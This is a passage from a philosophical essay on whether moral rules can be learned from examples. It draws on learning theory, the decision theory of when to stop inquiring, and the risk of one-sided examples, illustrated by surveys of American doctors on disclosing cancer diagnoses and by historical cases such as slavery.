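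Learning theorists measure this flexibility with the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A set of rules shatters a group of cases if, for every way of assigning verdicts to those cases, at least one of the rules fits. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the rules can shatter. It is 1 for rules of the form "younger than *a*". It is 2 for rules of the form "aged between *a* and *b*", because these can fit any verdicts on two patients of different ages but cannot include the youngest and oldest of three while excluding the one in the middle. As Harman and Kulkarni explain, if the VC dimension is finite, one can calculate how many examples will make the best-fitting rule almost as accurate as the best rule on the list, whatever the mix of cases. If it is infinite, no number of examples guarantees this accuracy for every mix.

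A short rule may belong to a very flexible family of rules. In Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009), a symposium on Harman and Kulkarni's book, the philosopher Michael Strevens describes the VC dimension as a measure of "wiggle room". His example is the family of sine curves, which have only two adjustable numbers but can pass close to almost any set of points if the waves are narrow enough. "Tell patients the truth unless it would be unkind" is just as flexible if the doctor may decide what was unkind after each case. It will fit all twenty cases in which she kept silent, but it would have fitted twenty disclosures equally well, so the fit is no evidence for it. The cases can be evidence for or against the rule only if she decides beforehand what counts as unkind.

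The statistician Glenn Shafer objects in the same symposium that guarantees based on VC dimension need "cosmic sample sizes" before they become interesting. He thinks the practical success of Vapnik's methods owes more to choosing the right features to compare, and he would have liked Harman and Kulkarni to discuss how people make that choice. They reply that it is crucial but "much more an art than a science". The mathematics applies only after someone has decided what to record about each patient, and that decision requires the sense of relevance that O'Neill found missing from Winch's account of examples.

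A learner who fears that her list of candidate rules is too narrow can start with inflexible rules and move to more flexible ones only when the improvement in fit justifies the added flexibility. Harman and Kulkarni report that such a method, which Vapnik called structural risk minimisation, can eventually get as close as one likes to the best possible rule. But the learner can no longer set in advance a number of examples that will be enough whatever the world is like.

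### Reaching the right rule without knowing it

Some theorists study learners who have no such number and make no assumptions about probability. They ask only whether a method will eventually settle on the right answer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold founded this field in the 1960s, and Gold called this kind of success "identification in the limit".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist accepts that they are after seeing one black raven, and changes her mind only if she sees a raven of another colour. She is right from the start if every raven she will ever see is black, and otherwise from the moment she sees one that isn't. If all the ravens are black, a sceptical ornithologist who refuses to go beyond her evidence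 never answers the question. The bold one is sure to end up with the right answer, but she may never be certain that she has it, because "no bell tolls", as William James put it, to tell her so.

A doctor could treat "every patient who asks deserves a truthful answer" in the same way. But many moral rules have exceptions, and it can be a mistake to keep such a rule until something refutes it. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between the hypotheses that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. Any finite number of black swans could be exceptions to the first hypothesis, so someone who waits for a refutation may hold on to it forever. Similarly, a consultant who believes in withholding the truth from patients can dismiss each one this harms as a special case. A better method is to switch hypotheses whenever more than, say, 70 per cent of the swans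 seen so far fit the other one. If either hypothesis is true, its exceptions will eventually run out and this method will settle on it.

*Language Generation in the Limit* reports Gold's proof that no learner can always identify an unknown language from example sentences, even for some simple families of languages. The learner hears the sentences one at a time and guesses the language after each. In the paper's description of the Gold-Angluin model, an adversary supplies the sentences and can choose their order.

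A child who hears only which acts are allowed, never which are forbidden, may never settle on the right rule. Suppose that either everything is allowed or only the acts on some finite list are. To learn that everything is allowed, she must guess so after hearing of only finitely many acts. But those acts might be the whole list, and then nothing she hears will contradict her guess. She could return to the narrow rule after enough repetitions, but a teacher who allows everything could repeat old acts until she does, then mention a new one, and keep her switching forever.

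Johnson (2004) describes how people have used this theorem against empiricism about language. They argue that if nobody corrects a child who has guessed too expressive a language, something innate must stop her from making that guess. Johnson adds that views differ on what the theorem shows. The argument is weaker against moral empiricism, because children hear plenty of objections and can also see which acts go unpunished. Ordinary parents also don't pick examples to mislead their children. If the examples are something like random draws, a child can use the size principle to avoid too broad a guess.

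Even where identification in the limit is possible, it offers the doctor little help today. A learner who tossed a coin for her first million cases and only then adopted the bold method would also reach the truth in the end. Strevens makes a related objection to Harman and Kulkarni in Abstracta. A traveller about to board an aircraft wants to hear that there is good reason to believe the theory behind its design, but in Strevens's view learning theorists can say only that the method which produced the theory will eventually lead to the truth. Harman and Kulkarni reply that the examples, together with the features of the new case, are evidence for the verdict on it. They also distinguish the theory of limits, which concerns an endless stream of data, from their own, which concerns the next cases to turn up. Their reply is convincing where the finite guarantee applies, because the doctor can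 then attach an error rate to her rule, but Strevens's objection stands if she knows only that her method works in the limit.

### When looking further costs too much

These results don't determine how much risk the doctor should accept. Under the standard decision-theoretic rule, she should stop when the drawbacks of further inquiry outweigh its expected benefits.

Earlier, the doctor was 90 per cent confident that silence was right but could spend five minutes asking the man how much he wanted to know. Suppose that a wrong choice would do 100 units of harm and a right one none. If she acts now, her expected loss is:

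0.1 × 100 = 10

If she could learn for certain what was right, her expected loss would be zero. Information is therefore worth at most 10 units to her, and less if it is not fully reliable. If asking takes five minutes and she values that time at 1 unit, she should ask. She should not begin an inquiry that would itself involve a loss of 12 units, however reliable it is.

Imperfect information is valuable to her only if it could change what she does. Suppose she can consult a colleague who gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right. If he recommends telling, the probability that telling is right rises from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. She would still keep quiet, so his advice is worth nothing. The same recommendation from a colleague who was right 95 per cent of the time would raise the probability to 68 per cent, and consulting him would be worth 5 units.

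A doctor who asked only whether one more opinion could change her decision, though, would stop too soon. She might have two colleagues who judge independently and are each right 80 per cent of the time. Neither opinion alone would change her decision, but if both colleagues recommend telling, the probability that telling is right is 64 per cent and she should change her mind. Consulting the pair is therefore worth 2.8 units.

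The losses may also be unequal. Suppose wrongly staying silent carries a loss of 100 units, but wrongly telling carries a loss of only 20. She should still keep quiet on her present evidence, because her expected loss is 10 from silence and 18 from telling. But the first colleague's advice could now change her mind, and hearing it would reduce her expected loss by 4.4 units.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) extend this method from facts about the world to moral questions. They define moral information as anything that ought to change a person's degree of belief in some fundamental moral claim. It could be an argument, an intuition or an experience, so a moral empiricist's examples can qualify.

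In one of their cases, the head of a foundation can give $10 million to a malaria charity, which would provide 100,000 extra years of healthy human life, or to campaigns that would let 380 million hens live cage-free. She is 99 per cent sure that freeing the hens from cages would have no value, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that each hen's improved life, which lasts about a year, is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If so, the hens' improved lives would be worth 3.8 million healthy human years in total. A 1 per cent chance of that has an expected value of only 38,000 years, so she should choose the malaria charity.

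If she could find out the truth about hens, she would have a 1 per cent chance of learning that she should switch, which would gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the charity's price of $100 a year. In practice she can only study what philosophers have written, and the value of doing that falls steeply the less reliable she thinks it is.

| Reliability of philosophical argument | Value of studying it first |
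|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | about $300,000 |
| 70% | nothing |

At 70 per cent, the donor would give to the malaria charity no matter what she read. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also imagine a student, Sophie, who is choosing between supporting her family as a lawyer and saving lives abroad as an aid worker. With the numbers they choose, it would be worth spending up to sixteen of her forty working years studying ethics if that were the only way to be certain which career was better. They don't recommend this, because she might learn most of what she needs in far less time.

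Nobody knows how reliable moral study is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest estimating it roughly from experience, by asking how often a person has changed her view after a period of study and how much better her decisions became. They mention Christian Tarsney's objection that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence. They accept that people often overreact to new moral considerations, but point out that self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should. The doctor who learned to call patients "difficult" would count her change of view as a gain, which is a further problem for this kind of estimate.

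### How well moral examples meet the assumptions

Both the rule of three and the guarantee for a list require examples with correct verdicts. A biopsy can often show whether a diagnosis was correct, but no comparable test shows whether silence was right. When Shafer asked what learning theory could offer a juror, Harman and Kulkarni replied that they would first need examples of verdicts known to be correct, and wondered whether experienced judges could provide them. A learner trained on those examples would have a guarantee of agreeing with experienced judges, just as the doctor would have a guarantee of agreeing with her senior colleagues if she took her verdicts from them.

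Random mistakes by the colleagues do less damage. If they misjudge one case in ten with no pattern, the right rule will still fit better than other rules in the long run, though she will need more examples. But if they always misjudge patients with young children, she will learn that mistake too, and more examples will make her surer of it.

New cases must also come from the same source as the old ones. Shafer traces doubts about this to an exchange of letters in 1703. Jacob Bernoulli proposed that if the younger person had outlived the older in 1,000 pairs and died first in 500, one could safely conclude the younger was twice as likely to outlive the older as to die first. Gottfried Leibniz answered that new diseases appear, and no number of past deaths limits what nature may do later. Moral cases change too. A patient who can look up his scan report at home is in a different position from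 one who depends on his doctor for every fact.

Harman and Kulkarni accept that conditions change, but think the basic theory works well enough when they change slowly. Shafer himself offers a more useful reply, which is that the mix of cases can change without harm if the relation between the recorded features and the right verdict stays the same. If it is right to tell a patient because he wants to know, a rule based on that wish will still work when many more patients want to know. A rule based on age may fail, because age was only a rough sign of what patients wanted. This gives the doctor a reason to look for the features that matter morally, even when a cruder rule has fitted every case so far.

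The doctor may not know which source her patient belongs to. Shafer notes that opposing lawyers will place a juror's case in quite different series of examples, and he thinks machine learning has no method for choosing between them. The doctor's patient is both a man with a fatal cancer, of whom she has seen twenty, and a parent of schoolchildren, of whom she has seen none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 15 per cent for the first description and no limit for the second. The formulas can't make up for kinds of case that a sample has left out.

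The guarantee for a list also assumes that the right rule is on it and that the list stays fixed. If no listed rule is perfect, the doctor can at best find the least bad one, which Harman and Kulkarni warn may be much worse than the best possible rule. She also needs far more examples. A standard formula requires 2,120 instead of 199 to estimate the error rates of all 1,000 rules to within five percentage points, with the same 95 per cent confidence. If her concepts change as M's did, she will think of rules that she could not have listed before. If she adds one because it fits her old cases, the old guarantee no longer holds, because she has again chosen a rule after seeing the evidence. She would have to test it on new cases.

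Even an accurate rule may not explain why an act is right. Strevens points out that the rule that makes the fewest errors can be a useful shortcut and still be false. Thagard wants inferences to have practical importance as well as provide understanding. If he spent an afternoon confirming that everything in his study weighs less than 100 kilograms, his conclusion would be reliable but pointless. Harman and Kulkarni answer that they never offered a complete theory of induction, and that a learner's choice of list can reflect her wish to understand. The guarantee can still support using a moral rule as a guide, but it doesn't establish that rule as a standard.

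The stopping rule works only if moral losses can be compared. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider someone who ordinarily thinks killing a person is 1,000 times as bad as letting one die, but suspects that the two are equally bad. Her suspicion could mean either that letting die is as bad as she thought killing was, or that killing is only as bad as she thought letting die was. The stakes are 1,000 times higher on the first reading. The doctor could have the same trouble if she suspected that withholding the truth is as bad as lying. If the possible loss might be either 100 units or 0.1, then at 90 per cent confidence perfect information is worth either 10 units or 0.01. Sometimes this won't matter, because asking a question takes so little effort that it is worthwhile on either figure. Where it does matter, she has to make a further moral judgement about the stakes before she can calculate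 when to stop.

These difficulties make the exact numbers unreliable in ethics, but the doctor can still use the reasoning behind them. Suppose she asks the man, he says he wants to know everything, and she is now 99 per cent confident that she should tell him. If a mistake would still do 100 units of harm, further inquiry is worth at most 1 unit. Waiting two days for the ethics committee would use up time he needs to make arrangements for his children. That loss is greater than 1 unit, so she may stop inquiring and tell him.

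Her stopping point is provisional, and a longer record would not have made it final. The upper limit of 3/*n* never reaches zero, and the number of examples that the guarantee for a list requires grows without bound as the tolerated chance of failure shrinks. A learner who has identified the right rule in the limit gets no signal to stop. Further inquiry can be worth nothing, but only for a particular decision with particular stakes.

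## What a one-sided set of examples does to moral confidence

The young doctor's twenty cases were too similar to prepare her for a man of forty-five. Philosophers often describe this problem as "a one-sided diet", a phrase from section 593 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein wrote that a main cause of philosophical disease is such a diet, meaning that people feed their thinking with only one kind of example.

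### Wittgenstein's remark and its use in ethics

The sections around Wittgenstein's remark concern intending and meaning, not ethics. In the section just before it, an imagined opponent insists that someone who says "I intend to go away" really means it, and that a mental act of meaning gives the sentence its life. To support this, the opponent contrasts that person with someone who repeats the sentence only to mock the speaker, saying the same words without that act.

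Wittgenstein asks the opponent to consider other situations in which people would say this sentence. A guest might say it while looking for her coat, or a tenant while giving notice. One may feel something as she speaks and the other nothing in particular, yet both mean what they say. A philosopher who thinks only of the earnest speaker and the mocker will expect to find an inner act whenever someone means the sentence, and more pairs like that would strengthen that expectation.

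Philosophers can follow Wittgenstein's advice from memory, because anyone who speaks the language already knows many ways in which people talk about their intentions. Moral learners often don't have the examples they need to remember. The doctor, for instance, can't remember conversations with dying young parents if she has never seen one.

The philosophers who followed Wittgenstein in ethics worried mainly that examples lacked detail. O'Neill reports that Wittgenstein found it strange that books on ethics could lack a single genuine moral problem. He refused to discuss a bare outline of Brutus killing Caesar, but developed at length a case in which the demands of work conflicted with those of marriage. Winch later complained about trivial examples, such as returning library books. Both wanted more detail, but detailed examples can still all be of one kind, and critics have since accused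 Wittgenstein's followers of relying on such examples.

### Chance error and bias

The doctor might go wrong because she has seen too few cases and happened to see unusual ones. Seeing more cases reduces this chance error. She might also go wrong because the way cases reach her biases her conclusion in the same direction every time. Seeing more cases from the same source doesn't reduce this bias.

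Suppose 60 per cent of all dying patients want to know their prognosis, but only 45 per cent of those at her hospital do, because families who prefer silence tend to choose that hospital. She asks twenty patients there, and nine say yes. The usual 95 per cent range for her estimate runs from about 23 to 67 per cent, which includes the true figure for patients in general. If she asks 2,000 patients and 45 per cent say yes, the range shrinks to between 43 and 47 per cent, well below the true figure. She was better off with the small sample because it left her unsure.

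Bias has the same effect on the rule of three, which puts the exception rate below about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an exception. Suppose she has seen 300 cases of silence and all went well, but they cover only 80 per cent of the situations she may meet. In that 80 per cent, exceptions should be rarer than 1 in 100. She has no evidence about the rest, where silence could go wrong every time. Her limit for all situations is therefore:

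0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

More cases of the familiar kind barely change this figure, whereas a few of the missing kind change it a great deal.

| Faultless cases seen | Limit for familiar situations | Limit for missing situations | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 familiar | 1% | 100% | 20.8% |
| 320 familiar | 0.94% | 100% | 20.75% |
| 3,000 familiar | 0.1% | 100% | 20.08% |
| 300 familiar and 20 of the missing kind | 1% | 15% | 3.8% |

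However many familiar cases she sees, the limit stays above 20 per cent. Twenty cases of the missing kind do far more for her than 2,700 extra familiar ones. (In the last row, she can be at least 90 per cent confident of the combined limit, because each of its two parts could fail 5 per cent of the time.)

The 100 per cent is a worst case, not a prediction. If the doctor has reason to think that younger patients want much the same things as older ones, she can use a lower figure, but that reason has to come from outside the 300 cases. She also needs outside evidence that her cases cover 80 per cent of situations. If they covered only 60 per cent, they would look the same to her, but the limit couldn't fall below 40 per cent.

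This worry is different from Murdoch's claim that moral learning is endless. M could see D in every mood and every kind of company and still have more to learn about her. The doctor could study the records of every patient who ever died on her ward and still have a one-sided set. A doctor who draws cases at random from all the patients she may meet will never run out of them, but her errors will shrink as she goes. She may be justified in acting after a hundred cases, while a colleague who has spent thirty years seeing patients much like one another may not be.

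### Four kinds of one-sidedness

A set of examples can be one-sided in which situations it includes, who describes them, who judges them and which details are missing. The examples from the doctor's ward are one-sided in all four ways.

| Source of one-sidedness | On the doctor's ward | What she can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | Every patient was over seventy, with a family that wanted silence | How silence affects a young parent |
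| Describers | Senior doctors wrote the notes | What the patients thought was happening |
| Judges | The same doctors decided that silence had gone well | Whether the patients or their widows would agree |
| Missing details | The notes record pain and sleep, but not unfinished business | Whether silence cost a patient the chance to make a will |

Correcting one fault can leave the others in place. If the hospital admitted more young parents, the doctor would see a wider range of situations, but senior doctors would still write the notes and decide what had gone well.

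The choice of description matters even before anyone judges a case. O'Neill criticises what she calls problem-centred ethics, which applies principles to problems in fields such as medicine and law, because it often adopts the professions' own accounts of what the problems are. People who share such an account can still disagree about the solution, which makes their shared assumptions easy to miss. For example, the ward staff might argue about whether a patient's daughter who "isn't coping" needs a sedative or a week's rest, without asking whether it is fair that she nurses her father alone while her brothers stay away. O'Neill mentions a compliant but burdened family member, whose position someone might come to see as akin to slavery.

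A doctor's policy can also determine which situations she sees. If she never tells patients that they are dying, she won't see how anyone responds to hearing it from her. The patients she meets who do know may have overheard a remark in the corridor or read their own notes. If they react badly, she may blame the information rather than how they got it, and become surer that she should never tell. She will keep seeing calm, uninformed patients, but she can't learn from them that telling them would have been worse.

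### What American doctors learned from experience

Surveys of American doctors show how this can happen to a whole profession. In 1961 Donald Oken published a study of doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago, about 90 per cent of whom preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Even those who did tell often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy", as Tomori, Angelos and Bennett recount in *Communication*. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* gives the number of doctors in Oken's survey as 219. It also cites a 1960 survey of 5,000 physicians, in which only 16 per cent said they always told their patients.

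Opinion then reversed. For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97 per cent preferred to tell patients their diagnosis.

The exact size of this change is uncertain because most of the staff did not reply, and those who favoured telling may have been more likely to. Even if everyone who didn't reply had preferred not to tell, about 37 per cent would have been in favour. That is still far above the roughly 10 per cent in Oken's survey, though differences between the hospitals could explain some of the gap. The questionnaires also recorded doctors' stated preferences, which may not match what they did. And they covered diagnosis, whereas the young doctor has to decide about a prognosis.

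In both surveys, doctors gave clinical experience as the main reason for their policy. Novack and colleagues concluded that experience had shaped "two opposite policies". Doctors who cited experience for keeping quiet in 1961 therefore offered the same support as doctors who cited it for telling patients in 1977. If doctors cite experience about equally often whether their policy is good or bad, citing it is hardly any evidence that the policy is good.

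Experience may also have made them more confident. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* quotes a doctor named Collins, who wrote in 1927 that the longer he practised, the more convinced he became that every physician should "cultivate lying as a fine art". If Collins judged a lie by whether the patient stayed calm, every lie that seemed to work would have confirmed his view. A patient who saw through a lie might have pretended to believe it for the doctor's sake, and Collins would have counted that as a success.

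Both policies could have been right in their own time. Tomori, Angelos and Bennett describe how many doctors in the 1950s expected their cancer patients to die regardless of treatment, and feared that hearing the diagnosis would take away all hope. As treatment improved, patients had more reason to hope and more decisions to make. If telling patients did more harm in 1961 than in 1977, doctors in both years may have learned accurately from the conditions they worked in.

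But evidence against the older policy was already available. Tomori and colleagues cite a 1950 study by Kelly and Friesen, in which 89 of 100 cancer patients and 82 of 100 patients without known cancer said they would want to know. In 1957 Samp and Curreri reported that 87 per cent of the clinic patients and relatives who answered thought doctors should tell patients. Support was lower among the general public, but between 60 and 64 per cent of Americans still gave a clear yes in surveys from 1948, 1955 and 1962. Patients' wishes therefore can't explain much of the reversal unless doctors had begun to pay more attention to those wishes.

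These surveys of patients also had a gap. Someone who doesn't know she has cancer can't say whether she is glad nobody told her, and asking her would reveal the diagnosis. Kelly and Friesen's cancer patients presumably knew their diagnosis, and people may come to approve of whatever their doctors did. The patients without known cancer were only imagining the choice. Still, the two groups had different reasons to be mistaken, and large majorities of both wanted to know.

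The doctors of 1961 seem to have lacked cases less than they lacked a reason to count such evidence. When Oken asked further questions, their answers suggested that they had based their policy on feelings and convictions they already had, even though they credited experience. One doctor in an earlier Philadelphia survey described a patient who seemed healthy until he learned that he had cancer, then lost interest in life and declined until he died. The doctor took this as a reason not to tell patients, but the cancer might have made the man decline just as fast without the news.

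Many things changed between the surveys besides the supply of examples. Tomori and colleagues describe a change in what doctors counted as a benefit. Under the older, paternalistic model, a benefit was whatever the doctor judged to be medically good for the patient. Under the newer one, doctors also had to consider the patient's own beliefs and goals. A calm but uninformed patient could count as a success under the older model and a failure under the newer one. Informed consent also gained a firmer place in law and ethics. *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report Congress had requested from the President's Commission, treated it as an ethical duty based on patients' well-being and self-determination.

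An editorial in the BMJ, *Talking to patients about cancer*, attributes the gradual change in practice to patients' needs. That may be partly right, but according to *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?*, the causes of paternalism's decline are notoriously hard to identify. The surveys show that experience did not determine the doctors' policy, but not how much of the change came from better evidence and how much from better treatment, the law or fashion.

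Training probably mattered too. Novack and colleagues' respondents put more emphasis on medical school and hospital training than Oken's had. UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients* reports a later study in which older doctors were less willing to offer a prognosis. The researchers thought "wisdom born of experience" might have made these doctors cautious, but considered it more likely that their teachers in the 1950s and 1960s had taught them to protect patients from bad news. If so, the doctors had learned from their teachers how to interpret the cases they met later, and still interpreted them that way after decades of practice.

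The newer doctors may have been right and still too confident. In the survey by Novack and colleagues, they reported being less likely than Oken's respondents to change their policy or let research sway them. Novack and colleagues thought that these doctors, like Oken's respondents, were relying on emotional conviction rather than properly designed studies.

*Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) reports a survey of 800 Americans aged 65 or over. Among European Americans, 69 per cent thought a doctor should tell a patient about a terminal prognosis, as did 63 per cent of African Americans, compared with 48 per cent of Mexican Americans and 35 per cent of Korean Americans, many of whom preferred the family to handle such matters. A doctor whose patients were mostly European American could easily have assumed that all patients shared their preference.

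It would also be a mistake to treat relatives' views as those of a whole culture. Tse, Chong and Fok (2004), in *Breaking bad news*, note that many Chinese families object to telling the patient and that doctors often comply, but that most people in a Hong Kong population study wanted the information. A doctor there who listened only to families would get a different answer from one who asked potential patients. She could not learn from either answer what a particular patient wants, which is one reason the young doctor's question to her patient was more useful than another twenty cases would have been.

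### The examples philosophers use

Philosophers choose many of their examples and could in principle choose a balanced set, but their critics think they haven't. O'Neill argues that Winch and other Wittgensteinians relied too heavily on literature, especially novels. Her main objection is that the text settles how readers should interpret the case. In *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov kills a pawnbroker, and nobody can reasonably suggest that she survived his attack and someone else finished her off. Outside novels, people have to take such doubts seriously. If the notes say that a patient doesn't want to know his prognosis, the doctor has to consider whether the patient said so himself or his son said it for him.

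Readers who share a text may therefore agree more easily than people who face the same situation in life, and may take their agreement for moral insight. Readers also don't have to act. As O'Neill points out, no reader has to decide whether to turn Raskolnikov in. Novels deal mostly with private crises, so philosophers who draw on them have said much about personal relations and little about the dilemmas of public and working life.

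O'Neill also objects that the Wittgensteinian question of what "we" want to say about an example presupposes that the people discussing the example share a moral outlook. Like-minded readers will reach a consensus, but if they meet someone from another tradition who disagrees, they may conclude that the two sides can't communicate, and so lose the chance to learn from the disagreement. She thinks this easily leads to conservatism and relativism, though she allows that Winch and some others tried to avoid that.

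A defender of literary examples could reply that novels supply details that case notes leave out, such as what it is like to lie awake and guess at one's own diagnosis. Novels can also correct one another. Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre* presents Rochester's first wife as a madwoman in the attic, and Jean Rhys's *Wide Sargasso Sea* retells the story from the wife's side. So the authority of a text is less complete than O'Neill suggests. But a reader who knew only *Jane Eyre* would not learn the wife's side, however carefully they studied the book.

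Hämäläinen (2020), in *A Case for Moral History*, argues that the Wittgensteinian tradition itself uses a one-sided set of examples, mostly about recognising and attending to another person or creature. She accepts that these examples are important, but thinks that overusing them, together with a certain idea of "philosophical grammar", distracts philosophers from how morality changes over time. In her view, this neglect doesn't do justice to Wittgenstein's own thinking.

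Murdoch's story of M and D has the form that Hämäläinen describes, since it is about whether one woman can see another justly. It contains nothing about how "vulgar" became a word for people with D's accent. Similarly, a philosopher could describe one kind and attentive doctor in 1961 in great detail, and readers might admire him for keeping silent to spare a patient. They would not learn what the surveys of doctors show, which is that nearly all his colleagues also preferred silence and that doctors thought differently sixteen years later.

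Philosophers who prefer short, artificial cases have a different gap in their examples. Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, criticises decades of work on trolley problems, the dilemmas about diverting a train or pushing a stranger in front of it. In almost all these cases, an individual rather than an institution makes a single choice, knowing exactly what will happen, and the possible victims are identifiable people nearby.

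Much serious harm comes instead from small risks spread across many people. When a government raises a speed limit, it affects millions of drivers and can't know who will die. If the change adds a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of ten million people, the government should expect ten extra deaths. A philosopher may have a firm intuition that nobody may push a stranger in front of a trolley to save five others, and still not know what to think about the speed limit, where the victims can't be identified in advance and some people will die at any limit above walking pace. Fried argues that philosophers have refined their intuitions about a rare kind of choice while neglecting the kinds of risk that ordinary life involves.

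The usual defence of trolley cases is that they are simple on purpose. The philosopher holds everything else fixed to see whether the difference between killing and letting die matters. This can show that the difference matters in those cases. To apply the result to speed limits, she has to assume that the difference matters in the same way when victims are unknown and outcomes uncertain. She can't take that for granted if Dancy is right that reasons can change with their context. Even if her confidence about the trolley is justified, she may not be entitled to the same confidence about road safety.

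### Witnesses whom nobody heard

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks the most damaging gaps come from power. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), a study of Britain's abolition of slavery, she argues that people with power over others tend to confuse what they want from those people with what they have a right to demand. Reasoning among themselves seldom corrects this, because they share the same bias. In her account, people changed their moral beliefs partly because others, including the enslaved people whose interests they had ignored, challenged them.

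Caribbean planters could claim far more experience of slavery than most abolitionists in London had, but that alone was not a reason to defer to them. The planters chose which scenes visitors saw, described the workers as contented, and judged for themselves whether the system was working. In many slave societies, the law also prevented enslaved people from testifying against white people in court. Asking enslaved people whether they were content would not have supplied reliable testimony either, since they might have expected a beating for the wrong answer.

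People who have suffered an injustice can disagree about the remedy, so hearing from everyone doesn't guarantee the right answer. Argument may also sometimes work by itself, since some Quakers condemned slavery on religious grounds long before there was a mass movement against it. Anderson's historical claim is hard to test, because witnesses, religious argument, slave revolts and economic change all acted at once. But the argument here needs only the weaker claim that a judgement about how to treat a group of people is poorly supported if nobody in that group was free to dispute it, however many cases the judges have seen.

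Enlarging a one-sided set of examples does little to correct it, as the artificial intelligence system Delphi illustrates. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained Delphi on 1.7 million human moral judgements to predict how people in the United States would judge a described act. It matched people's judgements in more than 90 per cent of test cases, but those cases came from the same collection as the training examples, so they can't show what the collection lacks. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi has limited cultural awareness and is susceptible to pervasive biases. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that systems which learn only from examples depend on luck in their data, because they would have learned the opposite just as easily from bad data.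 Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, add that whoever decides which behaviour counts as "appropriate" has already adopted a moral theory, at least implicitly.

Slave-owning societies, like the doctors of 1961, mostly didn't know that they were missing anything. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) observes that most past societies committed terrible wrongs on a large scale, often while their members sincerely believed they were acting rightly. He argues that unless people today have a special reason to think they are an exception, they should conclude that their own society is probably doing something comparable.

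Williams also argues that a society can go wrong in many separate ways. It might be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, or how much it owes to people elsewhere. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident of her view on each of ten such questions, and that her errors would be independent. The chance that all ten views are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40 per cent. With twenty questions, the chance of at least one error rises to about 64 per cent.

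Like any induction, the induction from history can fail if the present differs from the past. More people can vote, publish and complain than in most earlier societies, and this may have removed some of the old causes of error. A defender of the induction can answer that many earlier societies also thought they had outgrown their ancestors' mistakes. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the improvements have no effect, and nobody knows how large their effect is.

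The argument also can't support a general distrust of moral judgement, because to count slavery as a past catastrophe, Williams has to be confident that it was wrong. So a person should be less confident that her moral views as a whole are right than that any one of them is. She need not become less confident that slavery was wrong. She has reason to expect a gap somewhere in her views, but no evidence of where it is.

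### Whether more examples can correct the bias

A moral empiricist can point out that people discovered most of these biases through further examples. Kelly and Friesen asked patients what they wanted, and the survey of older Americans found preferences that doctors elsewhere might never have encountered. Readers of Jean Rhys got a new example that changed how they saw an old one. An empiricist can therefore treat a one-sided set of examples as an ordinary fault that more examples can correct. People who turn to principles to avoid the problem may have learned those principles from the same one-sided examples.

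This is a good reply when somebody suspects the gap. But suppose two doctors have each seen 300 cases of silence that went well. The first doctor's cases are typical of the patients she will meet, while the second doctor's leave out a group that makes up a fifth of hers. Both feel equally sure, and neither could tell from her own records which of them has the incomplete set. The second doctor won't look for the missing patients if it has never occurred to her that they differ in any way that matters.

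Choosing examples at random can expose a gap that nobody suspected, especially a large one. If the second doctor picked twenty new patients at random from everyone she might have to treat, she would have about a 1 per cent chance (0.8²⁰) of missing a group that makes up a fifth of that population. For a group that makes up one patient in a hundred, the chance would be about 82 per cent. Random choice is therefore likely to miss a small group even when it contains the people who would suffer most.

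Random selection also doesn't change how people describe and judge the cases. If consultants wrote all the files, the doctor could draw a thousand at random from every hospital in the country and still have only the consultants' word for how the patients felt. She would notice that this matters only if she had heard a patient contradict a file, or had wondered why none ever did.

On her own ward, the doctor suspected a gap because she could see that her patient was younger than the others and had children at school. But he might have been seventy-five, with a family who asked her to say nothing, and differed from the twenty only in having an estranged brother he wanted to see before he died. She would then have thought his case was like the others, and felt surer than ever that she should stay silent.

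## Whether principles settle what examples leave open

A principle can apply to kinds of case that nobody has yet met, so one might have helped the doctor with the seventy-five-year-old who wanted to see his brother before he died. He resembled her twenty earlier patients in every way she had learned to notice. But if she had accepted the principle "Give patients the information they need to settle their affairs", she would have had a reason to ask about his affairs, even though no earlier case had taught her to.

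A principle might also have a justification that doesn't depend on seeing more cases. Mathematicians don't become surer that there are infinitely many primes when they find another one. If a moral principle were justified in that way, the doctor could believe it without worrying about how many patients she had seen or how alike they were. A principle can cover every case without being justified, though. The hospital handbook that permits whatever it doesn't forbid covers every act on the ward, but she has no reason to believe it.

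### Utilitarianism and consequences without end

Utilitarianism has the widest reach, since the principle of utility ranks any acts whose effects on happiness differ. People disagree about right and wrong, and Mill claimed in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) that utility at least supplies "a tangible and intelligible mode of deciding such differences". The doctor and her consultant could stop arguing about whether silence is deception and ask which course would leave people happier.

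Mill relies on experience to justify the principle of utility, because his evidence that happiness is desirable is that people desire it. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Someone who finds this self-evident doesn't need more cases to believe it, but she still needs them to predict what makes people happy.

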